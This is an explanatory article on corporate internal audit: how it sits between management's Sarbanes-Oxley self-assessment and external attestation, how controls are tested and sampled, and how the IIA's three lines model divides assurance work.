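# Internal audit between management's self-assessment and external attestation

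## Three ways to check a company's controls

Internal audit is a team inside a company that tests whether the company's controls work and reports its findings to the board of directors. In a large US listed company, it sits between two other checks. Management assesses the company's financial controls every year and publishes its conclusion. An outside accounting firm then examines the same controls and gives investors a formal opinion, called an attestation. This arrangement developed around financial accounts, but an internal audit team can test controls over anything. AI governance researchers have proposed one for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

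### What a control is

Suppose a company pays several hundred supplier invoices a month. A clerk enters each payment, and the bank releases the money only after a second person has approved it. This approval is a control because it makes it harder for one person acting alone to pay an invoice twice or send the money to their own account.

Most US companies take their general definition of internal control from COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013). COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body funded by five associations of accountants, financial executives and internal auditors. The framework defines internal control as a process, carried out by a company's board, management and staff, "designed to provide reasonable assurance regarding the achievement of objectives". Reasonable assurance is less than certainty because a clerk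 and an approver may collude, or a chief executive may order the approver to sign.

The payment control can also fail without any plot, either because it is badly designed or because nobody carries it out. If the approver sees only a list of totals, she can follow the procedure exactly and still miss a false invoice. If the screen shows her the invoice and the bank details, the design is sound, but the control still fails when she gives the clerk her password at the end of a busy month.

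The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard for auditing financial controls, *AS 2201*, distinguishes deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would not meet its objective even if everyone operated it as designed. A deficiency in operation exists when a well-designed control does not work as designed in practice, or when the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do it well, such as an approver who reviews every payment but cannot read an invoice.

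Faults in a control's design and faults in its operation call for different tests. To test the design, an auditor can do a "walkthrough", following a single payment from the clerk's screen to the ledger and asking at each step what could go wrong. Testing operation usually means taking payments from different parts of the year, checking each for the approval, and repeating the approver's comparison. The PCAOB ranks the evidence such tests ordinarily produce, from weakest to strongest, as asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and repeating the control oneself. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. A clean record is not enough either, because a year without a bad payment may only mean that nobody tried to make one.

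### The yardstick, and what counts as failure

Judging one control is fairly easy. Judging a whole company's controls takes some agreed list of what ought to be there, and COSO's framework, first published in 1992 and revised in 2013, is the usual one. It has five components:

- the control environment, which covers the company's standards of conduct, its lines of authority and the board's oversight
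- risk assessment
- control activities, such as approvals and the splitting of duties between people
- information and communication
- monitoring, through continuing checks or separate periodic evaluations

Seventeen principles set out the components in more detail. The payment approval is a control activity, while an internal audit of the payment process is a separate evaluation and so falls under monitoring.

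FM magazine's *Newly released COSO framework a fresh look at internal control* (2013) recounts that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, accepted the 1992 version of the COSO framework for reporting on financial controls. Companies don't have to use COSO, but management must name the framework it used, and the outside auditor must use the same one.

COSO's definition of internal control covers a company's operations, reporting and compliance with the law. US securities law defines a narrower set of controls, called internal control over financial reporting, which are meant to keep the published financial statements reliable. Factory safety controls generally fall outside this set, but payment approval is included because the legal definition covers assurance that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised.

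Within that narrower set, a material weakness decides the verdict. The PCAOB defines it as a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. "Material" means, roughly, large enough to matter to an investor. Because the definition concerns what could go wrong, a company can have a material weakness in a year when its accounts are correct.

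The shared password is a minor deficiency if the clerk uses it to pay only for stationery. If it releases every supplier payment and nobody compares the bank statements with the ledger, it is probably a material weakness, even if the clerk is honest. A monthly comparison precise enough to catch a material error might make the deficiency less severe than a material weakness. Several small faults affecting one account can also add up to a material weakness. A "significant deficiency" is less severe than a material weakness but serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting.

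The verdict itself has no gradations. With one material weakness, neither management nor the auditor may call the company's financial controls effective.

### Who does what under Sarbanes-Oxley

Management's duty to assess a company's controls and the external auditor's duty to attest to that assessment come from the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which the U.S. Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

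Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify every annual and quarterly report. They must certify that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have recently evaluated them. They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee (the board members who oversee financial reporting and the audits) about every significant deficiency in the controls and any fraud, however small, by people with a significant role in them.

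Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's financial controls each year. Management must state its responsibility for the controls and conclude whether they were effective at the end of the fiscal year. Item 308 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, reproduced by FindLaw, also requires management to disclose any material weakness it has identified and keep evidence to support its conclusion.

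Under Section 404(b), the accounting firm that audits the financial statements must attest to management's assessment. In practice, the firm tests controls itself and gives its own opinion on whether they are effective. If it finds a material weakness that management left out, it must describe that weakness in its published report. Management may not base its own assessment on the auditor's procedures and must confirm in writing that it has not done so.

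Congress exempted smaller companies and "emerging growth companies", a category for recently listed ones, from the attestation. The SEC has since widened the exemption for smaller companies. Grant Thornton's *SEC expands ICFR independent audit exemption* explains that a company no longer needs the attestation if it qualifies as a "smaller reporting company" and has annual revenue below $100 million.

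In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider exemption. Only companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least $2 billion would need an attestation, and newly listed companies would have five years before the requirement applied. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports the SEC's estimate that the requirement would cover 19.2 percent of roughly 6,000 companies, and that these hold 93.5 percent of the market value in public hands. Many of the other 80.8 percent are already exempt. The change is still only a proposal, and the comment period ends on July 20, 2026, according to Frazier & Deeter's *SOX 404(b) Changes*. All companies would still need management's assessment, as Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) points out. They would also still need an audit of their financial statements,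 in which the auditor has to understand the controls but gives no opinion on them.

Internal audit has no part in any of these duties. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require a company to have an internal audit function, and where listed companies must have one, the requirement comes chiefly from stock exchange rules. Management can meet Section 404(a) with finance staff or hired consultants. The Act's original text, the U.S. Congress's *107th Congress Public Law 204* (2002), does mention internal audit in Section 201, which bars the firm that audits a company's accounts from also selling it "internal audit outsourcing services". A firm that did both could end up judging its own work.

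### The three checks compared

| | Management's self-assessment | Internal audit | External attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking | Executives, with staff or advisers who answer to them | Employees or contractors who do not run the activity they examine | A public accounting firm registered with the PCAOB |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The company, at a fee the audit committee sets |
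| Who receives the report | Investors, through the annual report | The board or its audit committee, and the managers concerned | Shareholders and the board |
| How much access the checker has | Complete, since management runs the controls | Broad and year-round, over controls of every kind, if the board backs it | Whatever an audit of the financial controls needs |
| What it may publish | It must publish a conclusion and any material weakness it found | No opinion for the public; its reports stay inside unless the company releases them | It must publish an opinion, and an adverse one if there is a material weakness |

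The company pays in all three cases, so who controls the money, rather than where it comes from, helps explain why an outside auditor is more credible than an inside one. Section 301 of the Act makes the audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the external auditor, and bars committee members from taking consulting or advisory fees from the company. An executive who dislikes the auditor's conclusions therefore cannot simply replace the firm.

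On paper, the external auditor has very strong access. If management restricts the auditor's work, the firm must withdraw or decline to give an opinion, and Section 303 makes it unlawful for executives or directors to mislead an auditor in order to falsify the accounts. But the firm uses this access narrowly, to test the controls that bear on whether a material weakness existed on the last day of the fiscal year. The PCAOB does not require it to search for less severe deficiencies, and tells auditors not to report that they noted none, because the audit is not designed to find them all.

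An internal auditor can review the payment process in March, find that staff share a password, and return in June to check whether they have stopped. The same team can also review purchasing, data privacy or plant safety, which the external auditor has no reason to examine unless they affect the accounts. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605*, a position paper from the profession's international association, describes the function as the independent "eyes and ears" of an organisation. This is the profession's description of itself at its best. A team whose board takes little interest may not get the documents it asks for, even though it works inside the company.

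Internal audit also has nothing to offer the public directly, because it is part of the company. The Institute of Internal Auditors claims complete independence from management for its members, but it does not dispute the PCAOB's statement that internal auditors "are not independent from the entity". The PCAOB even counts internal audit's activities among the company's own controls, as a control that monitors other controls, whereas the external auditor's procedures are not part of the company's system. An internal auditor's opinion, if published, would therefore be another statement by the company about itself, and investors already get one under Section 404(a). The accounting firm's opinion is backed by registration with the PCAOB, regular inspection, independence rules and penalties for breaking them. Sarbanes-Oxley does not put internal auditors under the same regime, and Item 308 requires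 reports only from management and the accounting firm.

Internal audit reports are probably also kept private to encourage candour. They describe many faults that fall well short of a material weakness, and a manager who expected to read about them in the press would have reason to tell the auditor less. External auditors also report faults according to their severity. They report every deficiency they identify to management and the significant ones to the audit committee as well, but their published opinion depends only on material weaknesses.

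Internal audit's findings can still reach investors through the other two checks. Management has to disclose any material weakness it has identified, no matter who in the company found it first. Before forming an opinion, the external auditor should read the year's internal audit reports on financial controls and evaluate the deficiencies they describe. A finding about plant safety wouldn't reach investors through either check unless the fault could also make the accounts wrong.

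## How internal audit supports management's own assessment

Section 404(a) requires management to reach its own conclusion about the company's financial controls every year. Under the SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), management can satisfy this requirement by following the SEC's guidance or by other means. In a typical cycle, management chooses the accounts and risks that matter and identifies the controls that address them. Someone tests those controls, management rates and fixes the faults, and the executives sign a conclusion.

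Internal auditors often do the testing. KPMG's *The 2025 SOX survey* (2025) asked 146 people with good knowledge of their companies' Sarbanes-Oxley (SOX) work who had performed each part of it in 2024. For tests of whether controls operate, 53 percent named internal audit, 22 percent an outside provider and 10 percent the finance department.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) issued guidance on how far internal auditors should go in supporting management, *Internal Auditing's Role in Sections 302 and 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2004). The guidance isn't binding, and the IIA has since replaced the professional standards behind it, but still lists it as a resource on its *Sarbanes-Oxley* page. The IIA's basic position is that internal auditors may advise, test and follow up, but management must decide whether the controls are well designed and effective, what to repair, and whether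 it has enough evidence to sign.

### Choosing what to test

Management starts from the published financial statements and lists the figures that could be wrong by enough to matter to an investor. For the company that pays several hundred supplier invoices a month, the list would include its costs and the money it owes suppliers, but probably not petty cash. Management then identifies what could go wrong in each account on the list, such as a false invoice, a double payment or a cost booked in the wrong year. Size is only a rough guide, because a small account that rests on an executive's estimate can be riskier than a large one built from routine payments.

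Internal auditors may advise on this list and take part in the planning, but the IIA leaves the scope to management's project team. In practice, though, 36 percent of respondents to KPMG's survey named internal audit as the group that performs the risk assessment and scoping. Scoping matters because an account that drops off the list gets no tests that year.

Next, management picks the controls whose failure would do the most harm, which COSO's *Guidance on Monitoring Internal Control Systems* (2009) calls key controls. Typically, the failure of a key control could do material damage before any other control detected the failure. In COSO's example, an imaginary company has 11 controls against channel stuffing, in which sales staff push customers to take more goods than they need so that the company can book the revenue early. The company selects four: the tone managers set in sales meetings,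 the approval of changes to contracts, a review of sales staff's pay, and a review of unusual trends in sales and returns. The other seven may be useful, but testing them would add little to the conclusion.

Even after this pruning, KPMG's respondents had an average of 546 key controls in fiscal 2024, up from 463 two years earlier. The company has to document how each one works. The IIA lets internal auditors advise on the format, check the documents and help write them if management lacks the staff. It does not let them add a control that they find missing while describing a process.

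### Testing the design, then the operation

A tester usually begins with a control's design, since there is little point in testing whether staff operate a control that couldn't work. In the payment process, a walkthrough might show that the approver sees only a list of totals. The internal auditor can report this and recommend that the screen show the invoice and the bank details. Management decides whether the design is good enough and, if not, what will replace it. If the auditor designs the new screen or drafts the procedure for using it, the IIA considers her objectivity impaired, because she would be testing her own work the next year.

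Tests of operation take the most time. KPMG's respondents put them at 39 percent of all hours in the SOX programme, compared with 21 percent for tests of design. Ideally, according to the IIA, management designs the test and someone who neither owns nor operates the control carries it out, though internal auditors may help with both. Most of these tests examine a sample, so the result depends partly on which items the tester draws.

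### What 25 clean items show

Suppose the approver releases one batch of payments each working day, about 250 a year, and must check every invoice first. An internal auditor picks 25 days at random, repeats the checks for those days, and finds no failures.

If the approver really skips the check on 10 percent of days, each day the auditor picks has a 0.9 chance of being in order. The chance that all 25 are in order is 0.9^25, or about 7 percent. If the approver skips it on 5 percent of days, the chance is 0.95^25, or about 28 percent. (The formula treats the picks as independent. Drawing 25 different days from exactly 250 lowers the 7 percent to about 6.) The same sum gives the chance of a clean result for other failure rates and for a larger sample:

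| True failure rate | Chance that 25 items show no failure | Chance that 59 items show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 2% | 60% | 30% |
| 1% | 78% | 55% |

A clean sample of 25 is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of one day in ten, but not against one in twenty. At 95 percent confidence, it supports a failure rate of at most about 11 percent. Lowering that ceiling takes much larger samples. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from the US accounting profession's sampling guide, gives a ceiling of 2.4 percent for a clean sample of 125 and 1.0 percent for a clean sample of 300. The table assumes a large population, and a control that operates once each working day produces fewer than 300 items a year.

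The sample of 59 comes from accounting firms' practice. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked the sampling experts at six large firms how they test controls. The firms that gave figures typically planned for no failures in the sample, and most accepted a true failure rate between 5 and 10 percent. Depending on the rate and confidence level chosen, this produces samples of 22 to 59 items, which puts a sample of 25 near the lower end.

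The 7 percent is the chance of a clean sample if the control is bad, not the chance that the control is bad after a clean sample, which also depends on how many such controls were bad to begin with. If half of them fail 10 percent of the time and the other half never fail, a clean sample leaves about a 7 percent chance that this control is a bad one. If nine in ten were bad, that chance would be 39 percent. An auditor should therefore want more than 25 items when the company has just replaced its payment software and half its finance staff, since those changes make a bad control more likely.

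A single deliberate breach is even harder to catch, because sampling estimates how often a routine fails, and a fraudster may need it to fail only once. If the approver knowingly approves one false batch in a year, a random sample of 25 days out of 250 has a 10 percent chance of including it.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315* uses the term "sampling risk" for the possibility that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than testing every item would. A bigger sample reduces that risk but doesn't correct a poorly designed test. If the auditor looks only for a signature on each day's list, all 250 days could pass even though the approver never opened an invoice. A sample also doesn't cover dates outside the period it came from. Management's conclusion is about the last day of the fiscal year, so a sample taken from January to September needs later items added. In KPMG's survey, 63 percent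 of companies tested in two phases.

Small chances of error also add up over several hundred controls. If 20 of a company's 546 key controls failed 5 percent of the time and each got a sample of 25, about five or six of the samples would show no failures. The other 14 or so would show at least one, so management would probably still learn that something was wrong, but it wouldn't know about all 20 controls.

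### Rating the faults, fixing them and signing

When one of the 25 days shows a failure, the tester can test more items, look for another control that would have caught the error, or conclude that the control doesn't work. Two of the firms that Christensen and his colleagues surveyed would allow the auditor to double the sample and accept the control if no further failure turned up. An expert at another firm said the firm usually doesn't allow this, because more testing tends to find more failures. Doubling the sample also makes a faulty control more likely to pass. A control that fails 5 percent of the time has a 28 percent chance of passing a single sample of 25, but about a 38 percent chance if a second sample of 25 is allowed after one failure.

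Management then has to rate the remaining deficiencies. The internal auditor can supply the facts and argue for a rating, but management decides, and it has an interest in the outcome because a material weakness goes into the annual report and a lesser deficiency does not. COSO therefore recommends reporting every deficiency to at least one level of management above the person who owns the process, and significant ones to top management and the board or its audit committee. Boards may see less detail than this suggests. Only 15 percent of KPMG's respondents reported all deficiencies to their audit committee, while 42 percent gave it only a high-level summary.

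The managers who run the process are responsible for repairing a faulty control, and internal audit then retests it. If the company gives the approver a new screen in March, internal audit has months of daily items to retest before the year ends, but a change in mid-December may leave only ten. A control that fails 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of getting through ten items without a failure. Management may therefore lack the evidence to call the control effective on December 31, even if the repair worked.

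Finally, the executives sign. The IIA holds that management cannot delegate or abdicate its responsibility for complying with Section 404, so a favourable report from internal audit doesn't relieve the chief executive of that responsibility. Internal auditors may advise on what to report, and their head, the chief audit executive, may give management an opinion on the controls if enough audit evidence supports it. Accounting Today's *IIA paper helps internal auditors express opinions* describes executives who ask for such an opinion when neither they nor the chief audit executive knows what it would cover. The chief executive can then easily mistake an opinion on the 40 controls internal audit tested for an opinion on all the controls.

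### Whether these tests are independent

An internal auditor who tests the payment approval didn't design it, doesn't operate it, and doesn't work for the approver. COSO ranks reviewers by objectivity, with people who check their own work at the bottom, then colleagues and supervisors, and people with no stake in the control at the top. Internal auditors usually belong in the top group. In a letter to the PCAOB, the IIA (2026) accordingly describes internal audit's work under Section 404 as "independent, risk-based testing and validation".

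That fairly describes the auditor's position towards the approver. But management also uses the test as evidence for its own conclusion, which makes the test part of the self-assessment. The two descriptions conflict only when the audit committee asks internal audit whether management's assessment is sound. If internal audit carried out most of the tests behind that assessment, it is then judging its own work.

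Auditors call this a self-review threat, the danger that people will go easy on work they did or helped to shape. Even an honest auditor who left an account out of scope in January, for reasons that seemed good at the time, is badly placed to notice in November that it should have been included. How serious the threat is depends on what internal audit has done.

Internal auditors can be quite objective when they test individual controls for management. Their objectivity is threatened if the same team then reports to the board on whether the testing as a whole was sufficient. The IIA asks management, internal audit and the audit committee to agree on how far internal audit's tests count as management's own. With that agreement, the committee at least knows what kind of assurance it is getting, but the testing still lacks a review by somebody who took no part in it. At companies subject to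 attestation, the external auditor provides that review and may use some of internal audit's tests in doing so.

When internal audit instead audits management's testing, the finance department or a compliance team tests the approval, and internal audit repeats some of the tests and examines how the testers chose their samples. Internal audit can then give the board an outside view of the assessment. A weaker self-review threat remains if internal audit advised on the test plan. The IIA's recommended roles include advising on tests, performing them and independently assessing management's testing. Each role is reasonable on its own, but if one team did all three for the payment process, nobody would be left to check its work.

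Designing controls threatens an internal auditor's objectivity most directly, because whenever she later tests the control, she is also testing her own idea. The IIA allows an auditor to review a procedure before it takes effect or recommend that two people approve each payment, but it considers her objectivity towards a system impaired if she designs, installs or operates it, or drafts its procedures. But if management adopts her detailed recommendation word for word, she has effectively designed the control, although management still had to decide to adopt it.

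Running the SOX programme falls somewhere between these roles. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) found that 80 percent of audit heads at listed companies outside the financial sector were also responsible for the programme. In KPMG's survey, only 33 percent of respondents said internal audit owned it, while 62 percent said finance did. The surveys asked different questions, and an audit head can be responsible for a programme that formally belongs to finance. In addition, 38 percent of KPMG's respondents came from financial companies, where finance usually owns the programme. Even so, the lower figure represents many companies. The IIA sees little harm in an internal auditor tracking the timetable and passing on results, but it considers objectivity impaired once that auditor decides whether the work is acceptable or reassigns staff within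 the project. It is hard to see how anyone could be responsible for a programme of this size without doing either.

The IIA (2026) wants any revision of Sarbanes-Oxley to define internal audit and clarify its role in the assessment. A definition could specify which tests are management's responsibility, but a team that checked its own tests would face the same threat however the law defined internal audit.

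### Ongoing monitoring and separate evaluations

Internal audit doesn't have to supply all the evidence. COSO's monitoring component includes both separate evaluations, such as internal audits, and ongoing monitoring, which is part of daily operations. In one COSO example, software scans every payment for anomalies such as possible duplicates, and each day a supervisor investigates what it flags.

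Ongoing monitoring finds problems sooner, and it can cover every payment instead of a sample. But the people doing it are usually close to the control. The supervisor may have hired the clerk, or may be under pressure to pay suppliers before the quarter ends. Separate evaluations happen later and cover less, but the evaluator can be someone with nothing to lose from a bad result. These evaluations also check the monitoring itself, for example whether the supervisor investigates the flagged payments or just clears the list every Friday.

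Separate evaluations aren't always objective, though. COSO includes self-assessments among them, in which a unit's own managers evaluate their controls, and leaves readers to decide how much weight to give the results. According to the IIA, internal auditors can train those managers and lead the discussion without much risk to their own objectivity. If an auditor becomes the main source of what the managers write down, the assessment is no longer the managers' own, and the auditor can't review it impartially later.

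Ongoing monitoring and separate evaluations can partly replace each other. When ongoing monitoring is based on strong, direct evidence, COSO thinks a separate evaluation every few years may be enough. When risks are high or the business is changing quickly, evaluations should be more frequent. COSO published its 2009 guidance largely because it saw companies ignoring this trade-off. Some already had good evidence from routine supervision but still added redundant tests to support their conclusion. Others had little routine monitoring and made up for it with inefficient year-end evaluations. In both cases, the extra testing takes up internal audit's time at many companies.

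### How much time it takes, and from what

Respondents to KPMG's survey reported an average SOX budget of 15,581 hours in fiscal 2024, counting both staff and outside providers. Of the internal audit departments that took part in SOX work, 52 percent spent more than 40 percent of their total hours on it, and 33 percent spent more than 60 percent. The IIA's letter to the PCAOB overstates KPMG's figure, citing the survey as showing that most respondents were above 60 percent.

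The share of departments that spent more than 60 percent of their hours on SOX has risen from 22 percent two years earlier. But the share that spent a fifth of their hours or less also rose, from 13 to 27 percent, and the share above 40 percent fell from 57 to 52 percent. Some companies may be handing the testing to internal audit while others are taking it away. The survey doesn't follow a fixed group of companies, so a change in who answered could also explain these shifts.

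The Internal Audit Foundation, the IIA's research arm, got a lower figure when it asked audit heads how they expect to divide the coming year's audit plan. Financial reporting takes 30 percent of the plan on average where SOX applies and 4 percent elsewhere. Operational reviews, such as an audit of purchasing or plant safety, get 11 percent where SOX applies and 22 percent elsewhere, while compliance work unrelated to SOX gets 11 percent against 18. Those two areas account for 18 points of the 26-point gap in financial reporting. The differences in cybersecurity (8 percent against 10) and fraud (4 against 6) are small.

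The figures are consistent with SOX pushing out operational audits but don't prove it, because they compare different organisations. Many of those without SOX are public bodies, universities and charities, which have other risks and rules. Listed companies outside finance also have larger audit teams, with an average of 21 full-time staff against 9.7 in the public sector. Twelve percent of 21 people is about two and a half people on operational reviews, and 20 percent of 9.7 is about two, so a smaller share of the plan can mean just as much work. However, some listed companies are also much larger and have more to review.

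In the early years of Section 404, Compliance Week advised audit heads to seriously consider declining to lead the work, partly to protect their objectivity and partly to keep time for higher risks. The IIA advises the chief audit executive to discuss the work's effect on current and future audit plans with the audit committee. The committee can then pay for more auditors or return some of the testing to management before other audits, such as plant safety, are dropped from the plan.

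## The three lines model and its critics

If an audit committee in a large company hands control testing back to management, the work often goes to a risk or compliance team, which doesn't run the payment process but isn't part of internal audit either. The three lines model is the usual way of dividing the work between the people who run a process, the specialists who oversee them and the auditors. It developed in banking, and the IIA now promotes it for organisations of every kind.

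### The lines and the jobs in them

The first line runs an activity and owns its risks. The second line helps manage those risks through expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board and management independent assurance and advice on whether the company governs itself and manages its risks well enough. The IIA treats the lines as roles rather than departments, so one team or even one person can have a role in both the first and second lines.

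On a bank's bond desk, the trader who buys mortgage bonds and the desk head who approves her larger trades are both in the first line. Checking someone else's work doesn't by itself put a person in the second line. For supplier payments, the clerk and the approver are also both in the first line, because the approval is part of paying suppliers.

A compliance officer who reviews the desk's trades for breaches of market rules is in the second line. He doesn't trade, but he advises the traders and may have written the policy they follow.

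Model validation teams are harder to place. They check the formulas a bank uses to value bonds that rarely trade, and, like auditors, they can't do this properly if they built what they are checking. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, put model validation in the second line, next to compliance and risk control. This is probably because the trading desk usually needs the team's approval before it can use a model, which makes the team part of how the bank manages its risks.

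An internal auditor checks whether the validation team has reviewed every model the desk uses, whether the team's tests could have found a serious error, and whether the desk corrected the errors reported to it. She doesn't approve the models herself.

Specialists disagree about which line some jobs belong in. Arndorfer and Minto put a bank's back office, which confirms and settles trades, in the second line. The IIA puts back-office work in the first, along with human resources and building services, and reserves the second for work that focuses on risk. By the IIA's definition, a clerk who settles trades in the morning and investigates suspicious mismatches in the afternoon works in both lines.

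### From banking practice to the 2013 paper

Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call the model's origins opaque. Arndorfer and Minto credit the IIA with developing it in 2013, but the name is at least ten years older. A 2003 paper by the UK's Financial Services Authority noted that many firms had adopted a "three lines of defence" approach, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) by Protecht, a company that sells risk management software. In 2010, a European association of risk managers and one of internal auditors included the model in joint guidance on an EU company law directive.

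The IIA adapted an earlier diagram for its position paper *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), which recommended the model to organisations of any size. Operational managers formed the first line. The second consisted of the functions that management sets up to oversee risk, such as compliance, and the third was internal audit. The board and senior management stood above all three lines, which served them. The IIA wrote that second-line functions "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board because they may step in and change the controls themselves.

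Bank regulators liked the model. According to *The three lines of defence*, an article on Risk.net, the model was an important part of the 2011 operational risk principles of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. The committee referred to it again in its 2015 principles on bank governance.

### What the IIA changed in 2020, and again in 2026

The 2020 revision gave the board a much larger role. In the 2013 version, the board mainly received the lines' reports and had a general duty to set objectives and support the model. The 2020 version makes it answerable to outsiders for overseeing the organisation and lists its duties. The board decides how much risk the organisation will accept, hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves and funds the audit plan, and meets the chief audit executive without management present. The IIA concedes that the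 board is logically a line too, but left it unnumbered to avoid confusion. Senior management, which the 2013 model placed above the lines, now belongs to the first two.

The IIA also dropped the word "defense" from the model's name, explaining in its press release that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves (IIA, 2020). A bank that refused every loan, for example, would avoid bad debts but have no business. The old name also suggested barriers that a threat has to cross one after another, whereas an internal auditor who arrives in June can't block a payment made in March. The IIA addresses this problem only in a footnote, which explains that the numbers don't imply a sequence and that all the roles operate at the same time.

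The most disputed change was the statement that "independence does not imply isolation". The IIA wants internal auditors and managers to talk regularly, so that audits cover what matters and don't repeat the second line's work. Corporate Compliance Insights asked whether this would compromise internal audit's independence. Richard Chambers, who then led the IIA, acknowledged the scepticism but replied that independence had never meant isolation.

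He has a point, because an auditor who never speaks to the bond desk won't know that it has started trading something new. The IIA instead bars internal audit from making management's decisions and from giving assurance on anything it runs now or ran recently. But the IIA also describes internal audit as management's "trusted advisor and strategic partner", and advice can create a self-review threat even when the auditor has made no decisions.

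Compliance officers disagreed about whether the 2020 revision helped them. McCarthy, who was head of compliance at Computershare, argued in *Independence of the Compliance Function* (2020) that it failed to recognise how important it is for compliance to be independent. Compliance & Ethics Blog's *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement* welcomed the revision, because the 2013 version had put all of compliance in the second line and ignored the compliance officer's place in senior management. Both can be right, since McCarthy's complaint is about independence and the blog post's is about rank. The 2020 model lets a head of compliance report directly to the board, but describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines.

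The IIA updated the 2020 paper's glossary in September 2024 and replaced the whole paper with a new statement on July 8, 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*). The new version addresses boards first. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds that it keeps the core structure and includes more on how the lines coordinate and what to do when they overlap.

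The statement requires safeguards when a chief audit executive takes on second-line responsibilities, and so accepts that some will. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), whose members include corporate secretaries and company lawyers, had objected to the draft in March. It warned that such arrangements can blur roles and leave auditors reviewing their own work, and it asked the IIA not to present them as the normal structure. It also feared that others would turn a flexible model into a checklist for judging boards. Protecht offers a less charitable reading, that the IIA is extending internal audit into the second line's territory. Protecht's customers include second-line risk teams and the IIA's members are auditors, so neither is neutral about where the boundary should be.

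### Hard cases on the border

If one executive heads both a bank's risk department and its internal audit, she is reporting on her own work when the board asks whether the bank manages risk well. Under the 2020 model, internal audit is then not independent of risk management, and the board must get assurance on risk management from a qualified third party. Her auditors can still examine purchasing or payroll if she doesn't run those too.

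Internal audit decides what to examine partly according to where the risks are. If it relies on the executive's own risk department to identify them, a danger that department has overlooked will probably be missing from the audit plan too. An outside review of the risk department every few years might not catch this unless the reviewer also looks at how internal audit drew up its plan.

The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey in which 80 percent of audit and risk professionals saw no risk to internal audit's independence in any responsibility it shared with the second line. This is weak evidence, since the respondents were the people whose objectivity was in doubt. Their answers would not reveal biases they hadn't noticed in themselves, which are the more dangerous kind.

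Some second-line functions contain independent testing teams with their own methods, reviews and reports, and these teams often resemble audit functions, according to Internal Auditor's *The Three Lines Intertwined*. Such a team in a compliance department can test quite objectively whether traders followed a rule, but it is badly placed to say that the rule is bad if the department wrote it. Even with good methods, the team isn't part of the third line as long as it belongs to a department that helps management decide.

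A team that only inspects, has no say in policy and answers to the board could count as third line. The IIA accepts that some organisations have third-line roles outside internal audit, such as inspection and investigation. The team's name matters less than whether its members ever have to judge a decision that they or their boss made.

The model is most often difficult to apply in small firms, and the IIA has always allowed them a little flexibility. In 2013 it wanted all three lines to exist "in some form" in every organisation, but allowed small ones to combine some of them in exceptional cases. Internal audit should then explain the drawbacks of the combination to the board, and the firm should consider separating the roles later. A firm with no internal audit should explain to its stakeholders how it gets adequate assurance.

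A firm with 60 employees is usually better off combining the first and second lines and hiring an outside contractor for a few weeks a year to act as the third. The finance director then both runs payments and oversees their risks. The firm loses some challenge, but the 2020 model permits this. If the firm merges the second and third lines instead, one employee writes the payment rules and then audits them, which leaves nobody inside to question her work. A US listed company can't use its external auditor as the contractor.

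### Mapping who checks which risk

Once several teams check the same company, they can easily test one risk four times and another not at all. The IIA warned in 2013 that, in the worst cases, communication between them may amount to little more than a running debate about whose job something is. Combined assurance, which the IIA now calls integrated assurance, is the attempt to plan all this checking together. Its main tool is an assurance map. ACCA's *Four lines of defence and assurance mapping*, from an international accountancy body, describes the method as taking each risk in turn and considering what each line has done about it. For an imaginary bank, part of the map might look like this:

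| Risk | First line | Second line | Internal audit | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trader exceeds her limit | Desk head reviews positions daily | Risk control compares positions with limits daily | Audited last year | Supervisor reviewed it last year |
| A model overvalues bonds that rarely trade | Desk compares values with its latest sales | Model validation reviews the model yearly | Last audited four years ago | External auditor tests year-end values |
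| The bank pays a supplier twice | Approver checks each invoice | Finance monitoring team tests a sample | Tests a sample | External auditor tests a sample |
| A contractor leaks customer data | Contract manager asks the contractor once a year | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Three teams sample the supplier payments, while the only assurance against a data leak is the contractor's own word. Using the map, the audit committee could ask internal audit to rely on the finance team's tests and spend the hours saved checking the contractor. The IIA's professional standards support this approach by requiring the chief audit executive to coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work.

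Relying on the finance team wouldn't save all of those hours, since internal audit would still have to repeat some of the team's tests. A full row can also overstate how much checking was done. The bond-pricing row has an entry in every column, but if the desk, the validators and the external auditor all take their prices from the desk's own recent sales, the bank has in effect checked the value only once. A useful map therefore records how good each check was and what evidence it used, as well as who did it.

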